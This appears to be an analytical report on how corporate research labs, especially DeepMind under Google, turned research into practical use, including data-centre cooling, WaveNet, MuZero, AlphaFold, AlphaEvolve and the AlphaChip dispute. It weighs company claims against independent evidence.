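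The printer suited Xerox, which already knew how to build large machines that put marks on paper, lease them to big organisations and charge by the page. Personal computers needed cheap components, outside software and a different kind of customer. Xerox's own attempt, the Star of 1981, cost more than $16,000 and sold poorly. By then Xerox had shown PARC's work to Apple in return for a chance to buy Apple shares before they went on the market. Apple later sold computers with a similar graphical interface.

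In *Graceful Exits and Missed Opportunities* (2002) and related work, the business scholar Henry Chesbrough followed 35 companies that grew out of Xerox's research centres. They included 3Com, which sold Ethernet equipment, and Adobe, whose founders had worked at PARC on software that tells a printer how to draw a page. The combined stock-market value of those that went public eventually exceeded Xerox's.

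This comparison probably exaggerates what Xerox lost. A few very successful companies account for much of the value, and they created most of it after leaving Xerox, with new products and outside investment. Chesbrough and Richard Rosenbloom argued in a related paper that the successful companies had made money in different ways from Xerox. Adobe, for example, first planned to sell complete printing systems but prospered by licensing its software to printer makers, which Xerox might never have tried. The comparison also depends on the date, since Xerox's share price collapsed in 2000, which made the other companies look larger beside it.

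PARC's output had not fallen when Xerox passed up these opportunities, but Xerox's main market was changing. A 1975 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required the company to license its copier patents, and Japanese companies began selling smaller, cheaper copiers. Xerox's managers were trying to defend the copier business just as PARC was asking them to enter a new one.

PARC is weak evidence that corporate labs lose practical relevance over time, because Xerox made little use of the lab's computers from the beginning. It is better evidence that technology transfer depends on whether a product group already has the customers and sales methods an invention needs. Xerox turned PARC into a separate subsidiary in 2002 and donated it to SRI International, a non-profit research institute, in 2023.

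### IBM Research

IBM's researchers also saw others sell their ideas first. In 1970 one of them, Edgar Codd, proposed the relational database, which stores information in linked tables. IBM already sold a different kind of database and was slow to replace it. The company now called Oracle released a commercial relational database in 1979, two years before IBM. A later IBM version became a major product, so both companies made extensive use of Codd's research.

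IBM's research lab was at a scientific high point in the 1980s, when its researchers won Nobel Prizes in 1986 and 1987. But the company's business weakened as customers replaced its mainframes with cheaper machines. In 1993 IBM lost about $8 billion, and its new chief executive, Louis Gerstner, cut costs throughout the company.

Before the 1990s, IBM had set up some joint programmes in which researchers and product engineers agreed on goals and shared the cost. In the 1990s it relied on them much more, and it sent researchers to work on customers' problems. Researchers in a joint programme found out early what a product needed, and the engineers had a reason to use the results because they had helped choose and pay for the research. In return, the product divisions had more say over what the lab worked on.

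IBM could quickly use an outside discovery in its disk drives because it employed people who worked on the same physics. In 1988, European physicists discovered that a magnetic field can greatly change the electrical resistance of very thin layers of metal. Stuart Parkin and others at IBM's Almaden lab in California found materials and manufacturing methods that made the effect practical, and in 1997 IBM sold the first disk drives that used it to read data.

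From 1989, IBM also required its scientists to earn between 25 and 50 percent of the points in their reward scheme through patents, according to Arora and colleagues. The company's patents rose from 853 in 1992 to 3,626 in 2006, while its scientific papers fell from 1,212 to 602. The paper counts are uncertain, because the 2020 paper by the same economists and Suh shows a much flatter trend for IBM. The rise in patents also doesn't measure relevance directly, since a company that rewards patents will get more of them, including some that it never uses.

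Even if IBM's papers did fall by half, the lab's practical relevance may well have increased. A researcher who spends a year helping put a new part into a disk drive changes what the company sells, but may publish nothing. Of the three labs, IBM's fits the absorption hypothesis best, although it never became purely a product organisation. IBM's case also shows why a count of papers is a poor guide to a lab's relevance, because the count could fall just as fast at a lab that was shutting down.

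### Are famous labs a fair sample?

Bell Labs, PARC and IBM Research are famous because they made important discoveries. Few historians have written about labs that produced little of interest, so a list of famous labs makes corporate research look more productive than it usually was.

Fame can also make labs look less useful to their owners than they are. Customers rarely hear about the lab whose research improved a switch or a disk drive, but people retell the story of a missed opportunity as large as the personal computer for decades. PARC's laser printer made money for Xerox, yet it is much less famous than the PARC computer that Xerox failed to profit from.

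A further problem is that a lab usually becomes famous when its work is exceptionally good and its owner has plenty of money. AT&T, Xerox and IBM each dominated a market when their labs did their best-known work. Such dominance is hard to keep, so 20 years later the owner is likely to be weaker and the lab to have less money, even if ageing itself has no effect on labs.

The large statistical studies avoid some of these problems. They include forgotten companies, and one group consists of companies that had published in the early 1980s, before anyone knew how their research would turn out. That group's publishing fell by about 25 percent per decade, and this figure is therefore a better starting point than the three histories. But it is an average for companies, most of which had no flagship lab, and it measures only how much they published. A company that closed its lab and one that moved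 its scientists into joint programmes would both have contributed to the fall.

A fairer test of practical relevance would list labs as they opened and record what their owners used from them each year afterward, including small product improvements. StarCo's internal database provides nearly this record for one company. Without such records for many labs, the rate at which labs become less useful to their owners is unknown.

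DeepMind raises the same problem of timing. People ask about its relevance because of AlphaGo and AlphaFold, so they start from two of the most celebrated results in the history of AI. Most labs never produce even one such result, so failing to produce another in the next few years would be weak evidence of decline.

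## How much of DeepMind's work did Google's products use before 2023?

Between Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 and the lab's merger with Google Brain in 2023, Google and DeepMind announced at least eight uses of the lab's research in Google products. They included data-centre cooling, computer-generated speech, phone batteries, travel-time estimates and video compression. Most improved one part of a product that Google already ran. The two companies measured nearly all the results themselves, and the headline figures often cover a small part of the product.

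### The terms of the sale

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they negotiated limits on how Google could use its work. Trusted Reviews' *What is Google DeepMind?* lists two conditions: Google would set up an ethics and safety board to oversee the research, and nobody would use the research for military or intelligence purposes. In 2019 Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine *1843* that a contract gave the board control of any artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people at most kinds of thinking) that the lab created. Google and DeepMind would not disclose who sat on the board.

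None of the terms that became public required DeepMind to help Google's product groups. Most of its researchers worked on problems the lab had chosen, while an applied division under Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder, looked for practical uses. The division included a team called DeepMind for Google. Its size is not public, but the projects were small. DeepMind credited 18 people with its work on Google Maps and 22 with its work on YouTube, when the lab employed about 1,000. Both counts included Google engineers.

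The founders also spent years negotiating for more independence. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, summarised a Wall Street Journal report on the talks. DeepMind's leaders had proposed options including a partial spin-out and a legal structure that non-profit groups use. Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021 without agreeing to either. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review the lab's work. Google therefore kept legal control of DeepMind, but for nine years it mostly let the lab choose its own research.

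### What Google and DeepMind announced

The table lists the main deployments. The last column gives the latest public evidence that Google was using the work, though Google may have used it for longer.

| Deployment | Claimed gain | Baseline | Who measured it | Latest sign of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre cooling, advice to operators (2016) | Up to 40% less cooling energy | Same site with the advice switched off | Google and DeepMind | Direct control replaced it in 2018 |
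| Data-centre cooling, direct control (2018) | About 30% less cooling energy on average | Operation before AI control | Google and DeepMind | July 2022 |
| WaveNet speech in Google Assistant (2017) | Listener score of 4.35 out of 5, up from 4.19 | Google's best earlier voice | Listeners in company tests | Google has since built successors |
| App recommendations in Google Play (by 2018) | No figure in the 2018 announcement | – | – | May 2018 |
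| Adaptive Battery in Android (2018) | Just over 5% less processor use | Unclear | Google, among beta testers | Feature remains in Android, but its current model is not public |
| Adaptive Brightness in Android (2018) | 10% fewer manual adjustments | Android's earlier automatic brightness | Google, among beta testers | Same as Adaptive Battery |
| Arrival times in Google Maps (2020) | Up to about 50% fewer bad estimates in some cities | Google's earlier prediction model | Google and DeepMind | A Google web page from 2026 hints at continued use |
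| MuZero video compression at YouTube (2022) | 4% less data on average | YouTube's existing compression | DeepMind and YouTube | June 2023 |

### Cooling the data centres

In July 2016, Business Insider's *Google is using DeepMind's AI to slash its enormous electricity bill* noted that DeepMind had made no money for Google until its work on cooling data centres. The idea came from Jim Gao, an engineer on Google's data-centre team, who persuaded his managers to let him work with the AlphaGo researchers, according to Sequoia Capital's *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*.

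Google had already been applying machine learning to its data centres for two years when Evans and Gao (2016) described DeepMind's contribution in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*. The engineers trained neural networks on sensor records, such as temperatures and pump speeds, to predict the ratio of a site's total energy use to the energy its computers used. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so the system could rule out unsafe settings. When the engineers switched on the system's recommendations at a live data centre, it used 40 percent less energy for cooling.

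The effect on the whole electricity bill was much smaller. The same test cut the site's overhead, the energy used for anything except computing, by 15 percent. Google's data centres then used about 12 units of energy on overhead for every 100 on computing, so a 15 percent cut at an average site would save 1.8 units out of 112, or 1.6 percent of the electricity. That is still a lot of money for Google. However, the published evidence was a graph of one typical day of testing.

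Operators found the recommendations useful but laborious to carry out. In 2018 DeepMind gave the system direct control, with operators able to switch it off at any time. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* reported energy savings averaging about 30 percent in multiple data centres. The lab had narrowed the range of settings the system could choose, giving up some savings for safety.

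Better-controlled tests took place outside Google. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tried a similar algorithm at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. They alternated daily between the algorithm and the rules of Trane, a building-controls company. The algorithm saved about 9 percent of the energy at one site and 13 percent at the other. Buildings differ too much from data centres for these results to disprove Google's figures. But the Uptime Institute, in *AI cooling optimization* (2026), calls Google's 40 percent the industry's best-known benchmark and warns that such savings may be a poor guide to what other operators can achieve.

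The data centres may also not have used reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that made DeepMind famous. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count them as a confirmed case, because a system that only makes predictions could do the same job. If they used such a system, the savings would be just as real, but they would be weaker evidence that research on games had proved useful.

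DeepMind's controls were still adjusting Google's data centres in July 2022, according to The Star's *Can AI clean up one of the dirtiest corners of the corporate* (2022). By then Google was offering a similar service to cloud customers, and Gao had left to co-found Phaidra, which sells AI controls to industrial companies.

### Speech and phones

Google's products used WaveNet more widely than any of DeepMind's other work. The lab introduced it in 2016 as a neural network that generated speech one tiny slice of sound at a time, with 16,000 slices for each second of audio. Its speech sounded more natural than that of earlier methods, which mostly joined recorded fragments of a voice, but the prototype took hours to produce one second of audio.

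A year later, Google Assistant was using a version of WaveNet that ran 1,000 times faster. DeepMind's researchers had trained a second network to imitate the first while generating many slices of audio at once. DeepMind (2017) said that putting this network into Assistant took an "equally significant engineering effort" by its applied team and Google's speech team.

van den Oord and Walters (2017), in *WaveNet launches in the Google Assistant*, compared the new voices with Google's best existing ones. Listeners' scores for one American voice rose from 4.186 to 4.347 out of 5, while recorded human speech scored 4.667, so WaveNet closed about a third of the remaining gap. The gain was larger for a voice with only nine hours of recordings to train on, which rose from 3.418 to 3.966. Better results from less data would also make new voices cheaper to produce. WaveNet and a simpler successor that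 could run on phones later provided voices for Maps navigation, Voice Search and Google's cloud customers, according to Google DeepMind's *WaveNet*.

The work on Android, Google's phone software, had a more modest effect. Adaptive Battery predicts which apps a person will use in the next few hours and restricts the others. Google said at its 2018 developer conference that the feature reduced the number of times apps woke the processor by 30 percent, a figure that came from internal testing. Among the much larger group of beta testers, total processor use fell by just over 5 percent, according to Android manager Ben Poiesz in VentureBeat's *How Android Pie's Adaptive Battery and Adaptive Brightness work*.

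DeepMind may not be responsible for all of the 5 percent. The new version of Android also introduced stricter rules for background apps, which saved power as soon as a phone was switched on. Poiesz's team had first written a simple set of rules and asked DeepMind to beat it by enough to justify running a neural network on the phone. DeepMind succeeded, but VentureBeat's figures do not separate its contribution from that of the rules. Having to beat the simple rules was a stricter test than most research faces, and the researchers could discuss it with the Android team in person because both worked in the same London building.

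Adaptive Brightness learns from how a person moves the brightness slider. Beta testers adjusted their screens 10 percent less often, with almost no change in power use. When it announced the two features, DeepMind (2018) also mentioned earlier work on app recommendations in Google Play, but did not say how much the recommendations had improved.

### Travel times and video compression

*Traffic prediction with advanced Graph Neural Networks* (Lange and Perez, 2020) announced that DeepMind had improved the accuracy of arrival times in Google Maps by up to 50 percent in some cities, measured by the fall in the number of bad estimates. Maps was already accurate for more than 97 percent of trips, so if three trips in 100 had bad estimates, the 43 percent fall in Sydney would fix only one or two of them. This could still help millions of people, because more than a billion used Maps.

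Google Maps' previous model predicted the travel time for each short stretch of road with a simple statistical formula and then added the times together. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network that instead predicts the time for a group of about 20 connected stretches, so it could learn how a jam on one road spreads to the next. An early version would have needed millions of separate models, one for each group, so the researchers switched to a design that could handle groups of any size.

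Repeated training runs of the same model also gave slightly different results. Researchers can discard a bad run, but in a product with millions of users, small errors add up. DeepMind solved this with a method from its reinforcement-learning research that adjusts how fast a model learns. Long-term research was therefore useful in a product that nobody had planned it for. However, Derrow-Pinion and colleagues note that Baidu Maps, a Chinese competitor, used the same general type of network, so Google might have adopted this type of network even without DeepMind.

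YouTube's use of MuZero is the clearest case of DeepMind's research on games reaching a product. DeepMind created MuZero in 2019 to learn games such as chess and Go without being told the rules. YouTube needed to decide how much to compress each frame of a video without visibly reducing its quality. The engineers turned this problem into a game that MuZero won if it compressed a video better than in its previous attempts.

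*MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (DeepMind, 2022) reported that MuZero reduced the data videos needed by an average of 4 percent on a portion of YouTube's traffic. An improved version had saved 6.28 percent at the same quality in an offline test on 3,062 short clips. During training, MuZero simulated many possible choices before making one, but the researchers dropped this step when they tested the finished system because it was too slow, so the production version probably had less in common with the game-playing program.

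In the same month, a DeepMind researcher said that YouTube was using the system for most of its videos (Kahn, 2022, *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go*). Kahn called this MuZero's first full-scale business use. MuZero performed badly on slideshows, where it allocated data to the transitions instead of the pictures, and YouTube's engineers fixed the fault with hand-written rules. By June 2023, DeepMind had extended MuZero to decisions about how to group frames, according to Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023). The lab also worked on automatic chapter headings for YouTube, which were available on 8 million videos, according to 9to5Google.

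### Streams, the health app

DeepMind also tried to build its own product. In 2015 it agreed with the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals in Britain's National Health Service, to develop a phone app called Streams. The app alerted doctors and nurses when a patient's blood tests showed signs of sudden kidney damage. It used a standard health-service formula and no machine learning, so it depended more on good software and the hospitals' trust than on DeepMind's research.

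The lab soon damaged that trust. In 2016 Hodson, then at New Scientist, reported that the agreement gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients, most of whom had no kidney problem. Britain's data protection regulator ruled in 2017 that the Royal Free, which was legally responsible for the data, had broken the law by supplying the records for testing the app without properly informing patients. The ruling did not stop the hospitals from using Streams.

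Streams seems to have helped staff. In an evaluation published in 2019, Alistair Connell and colleagues found that staff using the app recognised kidney damage faster and missed fewer cases, although patients' recovery did not clearly improve. Nurses and doctors used Streams in daily care, which few corporate research projects achieve.

Google announced in late 2018 that its new health division would take over the Streams app. DeepMind had earlier promised that patients' data would never be linked to Google's products, and in a story archived under *DeepMind*, Fortune wrote that the move was "tripping alarm bells about privacy". Suleyman, who had led the health work, went on leave in August 2019 and later moved to Google. The hospitals that continued with Streams signed new contracts, but in 2021 Google said it would shut the app down.

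Streams reached its users but failed as a business after changing owners. It contained hardly any of DeepMind's research, so it shows little about whether that research was useful. Streams' history suggests that DeepMind lacked skills a product group needs, such as handling customers' data in a way they accept and keeping a product running for years. Google's own health division also failed to keep Streams running.

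### Google Brain over the same years

Google Brain had a much larger effect on Google's products than DeepMind did. Its researchers built TensorFlow, software for creating and training neural networks, which Google used internally and released for free in 2015. DeepMind switched to it in 2016.

In 2016 Brain researchers and the Translate team replaced Google Translate's phrase-by-phrase method with a neural network that processed whole sentences. Yonghui Wu and colleagues reported that the new system made an average of 60 percent fewer translation errors than the old one when people compared them on simple sentences. This figure came from Google too, and simple sentences are easier than most of what people translate. But the new method replaced the core of a product with hundreds of millions of users, while most of DeepMind's projects adjusted one component of a product.

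Brain's work also gave Google a reason to design its own AI chips. In 2013 Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, recognising their speech with neural networks would double the computing demand on its data centres. Its hardware engineers developed the tensor processing unit, a chip for running such networks, which was in use by 2015. DeepMind also benefited, because the fast version of WaveNet ran on a later generation of the chips.

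Closeness to product groups explains part of the difference. Brain's researchers worked inside Google, shared its software and could easily move between research and product teams. DeepMind was a separate company, mostly in London, whose leaders were negotiating for more independence from Google. DeepMind's own projects also suggest that contact with Google staff helps. The cooling work began with a Google engineer, and the Android team was on another floor of the same building.

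But the two labs also chose different problems. Brain worked on speech, images and language, for which Google already had popular products. DeepMind concentrated on learning to play games, and few products have clear rules and a score. When it did work on speech, it got WaveNet into Assistant in little more than a year despite the distance. The choice of problem may matter as much as a lab's place in the company, although the two are hard to separate, because researchers who work near a translation team are more likely to take up translation.

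Translate and the chips were also joint efforts with large engineering teams, so crediting them entirely to Brain exaggerates what the lab achieved. Brain's closeness to Google's products did not guarantee that Google would use its results quickly. The transformer came partly from Brain, but it reached most of the public through a rival's chatbot. Alba and Love's *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* described Google's April 2023 merger of the two labs as an attempt to avoid falling behind in AI.

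### Did Google get what it paid for?

As a supplier to Google's product teams, DeepMind was a poor investment for most of this period. It employed some of the most sought-after researchers in the field, but the uses it announced in eight years were mostly modest improvements to products that already worked well. Google could probably have obtained some of them from a small applied team. DeepMind charged Google for its work, but the payments followed the corporate group's internal pricing, so they are not a reliable measure of what the work was worth.

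DeepMind's defenders can reply that Google did not buy it to improve existing products. Hassabis planned to work out intelligence first and apply it afterwards, so the lab should have had few products in its first decade. Google also got researchers who understood the most advanced AI, and could later assign them to other work. On this view, better battery life and travel-time estimates were useful by-products, and the research should be judged by larger results such as AlphaFold, or by what the same people built after 2023.

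The defence is reasonable but, like the option argument for research, hard to disprove. It is more convincing for MuZero, which went from a paper about games to use on most YouTube videos in about two years, than for artificial general intelligence, which had no target date. The critics' case is also hard to test, because companies rarely announce small internal improvements or say when they stop using something.

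The announcements are evidence against the decay hypothesis for these years. Google had used almost none of DeepMind's work before 2016. New uses appeared in 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2022, with no clear decline as the lab aged. DeepMind's practical relevance to Google was low compared with Google Brain's, but it had been even lower at the start.

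## Which of DeepMind's scientific breakthroughs came into practical use?

Most of DeepMind's scientific fame comes from six results. People outside Google benefit most from AlphaFold and the weather models, while AlphaEvolve and AlphaChip are mainly useful to Google itself. AlphaGo had little direct use, and nobody has publicly reported a product made from a material that GNoME predicted first.

| Result | Headline claim | Use by Alphabet | Use by outsiders | Delay before first use |
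|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Beat one of the world's best Go players | None directly, but related methods reached YouTube | Go players train with similar programs | About 1 year for players, 6 for YouTube |
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | Predicts protein shapes almost as well as experiments | Isomorphic Labs designs drugs with its successors | More than 2 million researchers | Under 1 year |
| AlphaChip (2021, from Google Brain) | Lays out chips in hours as well as engineers do in months | Several generations of Google's AI chips | The chip company MediaTek | Already in use at publication |
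| GNoME (2023) | Found 380,000 stable new crystals | None known | Research data, but no known product | – |
| Weather models (2023) | Beat the leading physics-based forecast on most measures | Forecasts in Search and on Pixel phones | Public weather agencies | Under 2 years |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Writes better algorithms than experts | Data centres, chip design and Gemini training | Google Cloud customers | In use a year before the announcement |

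### AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean Go champion, four games to one. One neural network suggested promising moves, another estimated who was winning, and a search program used both to look ahead. The researchers trained the first network on human games and then improved it by having the program play against itself.

Google never sold AlphaGo, and DeepMind retired it from competition in 2017. Go players benefited most directly. Outside programmers used its published methods to write free programs such as Leela Zero and KataGo, which players now train with. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021 and found that the quality of their play rose after AI surpassed humans.

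AlphaGo's methods were more useful to Google than the program itself. They led to MuZero, which YouTube adapted to compress video, and to AlphaDev, which looked for faster ways to sort lists. In 2022 DeepMind contributed the sorting routines AlphaDev found to a free library that C++ programmers everywhere use, so rivals' software benefits from them as much as Google's does. The routines were up to 70 percent faster on very short lists but only about 1.7 percent faster on lists of more than 250,000 items.

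### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what it does and where a drug might attach to it. Working out one shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). In about five decades, researchers had worked out roughly 130,000 different structures, but they knew the amino-acid sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins.

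AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. It compares the protein with related ones in other species, because two amino acids that tend to change together during evolution are probably close together in the folded protein. A neural network combines these clues with patterns it learned from known structures. It then predicts the position of each part of the protein and estimates how reliable each prediction is. In late 2020, AlphaFold 2 came close to experimental accuracy in a contest where the organisers kept the correct structures secret.

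DeepMind released AlphaFold and its first few hundred thousand predicted protein structures in July 2021. A year later, the free database it runs with a European public research institute had grown to more than 200 million structures. Google DeepMind's *Impact stories* puts the number of researchers using the database at over 2 million, in more than 190 countries. Hassabis has more recently given a figure of 3 million, though both counts could include people who looked up only one protein.

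Research papers are better evidence of serious use. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, estimated that 218,000 articles used elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods, but Google DeepMind (2025) counted only about 35,000 papers that cite it. Many of the 218,000 therefore probably rely on AlphaFold only indirectly, through methods taken from another paper.

AlphaFold has also become easier to use without specialist help. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) found that AlphaFold's effect on how often structural biologists worked with computer scientists declined between 2022 and 2024. The paper attributes the decline to simpler tools and better tutorials.

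### What AlphaFold changed in biology

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted new experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49 percent higher than other structural biologists did. Google DeepMind supported the study, although Innovation Growth Lab's *AI in Science* says the research group kept full control of the methodology.

Hill and Stein, by contrast, found that the total number of new experimental structures hardly changed after AlphaFold. Both findings can be true, because Ampudia Vicente and Richardson compared AlphaFold users with non-users, while Hill and Stein counted everyone's structures. Hill and Stein also cite Yu (2026), which found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold. These researchers might have submitted more structures even without it. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers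 with similar records to reduce this problem, but matching can't remove differences that the records don't show.

AlphaFold did not reduce the number of experiments to determine protein structures, partly because biologists use its predictions in those experiments. In X-ray crystallography, researchers have to convert the pattern made by scattered X-rays into a structure, which is much easier with an approximate structure to start from. Among proteins with no similar solved structure, the share of experiments using such a starting point rose by 21 percentage points after AlphaFold, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*. By the end of the study period, more than half of these experiments used one derived from AlphaFold. Hill and Stein also suggest that expert scientists may prefer to continue the work they trained for.

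The best evidence that AlphaFold changed research comes from Hill and Stein, who compared proteins instead of researchers. They studied 570,000 well-documented proteins, of which only 8 percent had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. A predicted structure added little for those proteins, but it gave the first detailed information about the shape of the rest. After the release, basic research on proteins without an earlier structure grew by 15 to 40 percent relative to the others. New papers on these proteins were also more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes it less likely that interest in them was rising for some other reason.

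Hill and Stein found no similar increase in early drug research. In the three years after the release, scientists did not publish more tests of whether potential drugs attach to the newly predicted proteins. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep many of their tests secret, so some of the effect could be hidden.

Other signs of applied use are mixed. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that clinical articles were twice as likely to cite papers linked to AlphaFold as to cite ordinary structural biology papers. But individual researchers who adopted AlphaFold saw no such increase. Patents also cited AlphaFold-related work 23 to 34 percent more often, but other leading advances in the field had a similar effect. Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* calls the effect on applied innovation "moderate and mixed". AlphaFold's practical relevance is therefore well established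 for basic biology, but not yet for medicine.

### Isomorphic Labs

Alphabet's main attempt to profit from AlphaFold is Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that Hassabis founded within the group in 2021 and still runs. In 2024 Isomorphic and Google DeepMind introduced AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and the small molecules that make up most drugs. DeepMind at first published the method without its code. After scientists protested, it released the code later that year but allowed only non-commercial use of the trained model.

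Isomorphic Labs keeps its newer system private. The system predicts where a molecule attaches to a protein and estimates how tightly it binds, which helps chemists decide what to make and test. In February 2026, the company reported that the system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult benchmark. The company ran this comparison itself, and more accurate predictions do not guarantee better drugs.

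Large drug companies have paid for access to Isomorphic Labs' work. In January 2024, Eli Lilly and Novartis agreed to pay a combined $82.5 million up front, and almost $3 billion more if the projects met all their goals. Novartis expanded its agreement a year later. In November 2026, Isomorphic also announced a research collaboration with the drug company MSD, according to TrustList's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5 billion Series C*. The up-front payments are a better guide to the work's value so far, because most of the remaining money depends on drugs that don't exist yet.

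Investors have been much more generous. Isomorphic Labs raised $5 billion in November, its second multibillion-dollar round in six months, following one of $2.1 billion (Taylor, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5B series C months after $2.1B round*). With $600 million from 2025, the total came to $7.7 billion, according to *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026). Some of that came from Alphabet. Isomorphic would not disclose its valuation, so outsiders can't estimate what Alphabet's stake is worth.

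Isomorphic Labs has yet to test a drug in people. In January 2025 Hassabis said he expected AI-designed drugs to be in clinical trials by the end of that year. Almost two years later, the company reported positive results for cancer and immune diseases in preclinical tests, which use cells and animals, and said human trials were still ahead (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). Most drugs that pass preclinical tests fail in people. Even a successful drug usually needs several more years of trials, so AlphaFold's first large commercial return could come well over a decade after the discovery.

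### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve uses Gemini to improve computer programs. It builds on FunSearch, a 2023 system that Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* describes as using a similar approach on unsolved mathematical problems. FunSearch could change only one short function, whereas AlphaEvolve can rewrite hundreds of lines. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain how it works:

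1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a test that scores any version of it.
2. AlphaEvolve selects some earlier versions from a database and includes them in a prompt with their scores.
3. Gemini suggests changes to the code. A fast model produces many ideas, and a slower, more capable one produces fewer but often better ones.
4. AlphaEvolve runs the new version through the test, starting with easy cases so that it can reject bad versions cheaply.
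5. It saves the new version and its score in the database, then returns to the second step.

The test protects the process from Gemini's mistakes by giving a bad score to code that doesn't work. It also limits what AlphaEvolve can do, because a computer can score a faster algorithm in seconds but can't score a new drug without a laboratory experiment.

Google's largest reported saving comes from Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept another job even if most of its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for assigning jobs so that less capacity is stranded this way. Engineers tested it in a simulator and on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve hadn't seen, then introduced it in all the data centres. Novikov and colleagues reported that it recovered 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity on average.

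Recovering 0.7 percent of a very large stock of computing equipment is worth a lot of money. If the equipment had cost $100 billion (an invented figure), it would be like getting $700 million of equipment free. The formula had been running for over a year when the lab announced it, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

Google had considered deep reinforcement learning, the kind of method behind AlphaGo, for the same job. It chose AlphaEvolve's formula because it performed better and because engineers could read it, predict what it would do and fix it. AlphaEvolve also beat AlphaTensor, a descendant of AlphaGo that DeepMind built to find faster ways of multiplying matrices. As *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains, AlphaTensor was a specialised network trained by reinforcement learning, while AlphaEvolve relies on a general language model. AlphaEvolve multiplied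 two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 steps, the first improvement in that setting on a method from 1969.

AlphaEvolve improved code used in Gemini training to split large matrix multiplications into smaller ones. The code ran 23 percent faster on average, but total training time fell by only 1 percent, which implies that the code had taken up about 5 percent of training time. The saving in staff time is uncertain, because the white paper gives it as several months of engineering and the launch announcement as weeks.

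AlphaEvolve's first contribution to chip design was less impressive. It removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), an improvement that Novikov and colleagues acknowledge other design software found independently. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing TPUs and reported that it had cut the extra data written by Spanner, one of Google's main databases, by 20 percent.

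Google began selling AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) lists early users including Klarna, a payments company that doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and FM Logistic, a warehouse operator that improved its routes by 10.4 percent. Google chose these examples, and some describe only early trials, so they don't show what a typical customer gains.

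AlphaEvolve is evidence against the idea that flagship labs lose practical relevance. It appeared 15 years after DeepMind's founding, and Google used it in more ways than almost anything the lab made in its first decade. But it depends on Gemini, which people from Google Brain helped build, so only part of the credit belongs to the original DeepMind.

### AlphaChip

AlphaChip arranges the large memory blocks on a computer chip. It places them one at a time and gets a better score when the wires between components are short and uncongested. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google Brain described the method in *Nature* in 2021. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat those that took human engineers months. Google DeepMind inherited the project in the 2023 merger and named it AlphaChip in 2024.

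Critics argued that AlphaChip's developers had compared it with weak alternatives. Satrajit Chatterjee and other Google researchers found that an older method, simulated annealing, did better, but Google declined to publish their 2022 paper. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and mostly keeps those that help. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce AlphaChip in 2023. In their tests, simulated annealing and commercial software usually did better than AlphaChip. They also found that Google's code started from positions supplied by a commercial tool, which the *Nature* paper had not made clear. Kahng retracted a favourable commentary he had written for *Nature*.

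Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego researchers had not run the same method. They said the team had skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip is first trained on other chips, used much less computing power, stopped some training too early and tested the method on older kinds of chip. *Nature* reviewed the original paper and let it stand, with an addendum.

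The reply weakens the San Diego result considerably, since a method that learns from practice should do worse without it. But it doesn't show that AlphaChip beats the best alternatives, because outsiders can't test it on Google's confidential chip designs. Google has reported that AlphaChip's layouts for three generations of TPU needed 3 to 6 percent less wire than its engineers' layouts, but the dispute is mostly about how AlphaChip compares with other software.

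There is much less doubt that Google uses AlphaChip. Google said in 2025 that it had used the method for Ironwood, a newer TPU, and MediaTek has adapted it for its own chips. A company can reasonably keep using a tool that works well with its other software, even if a competing tool would do equally well.

### GNoME

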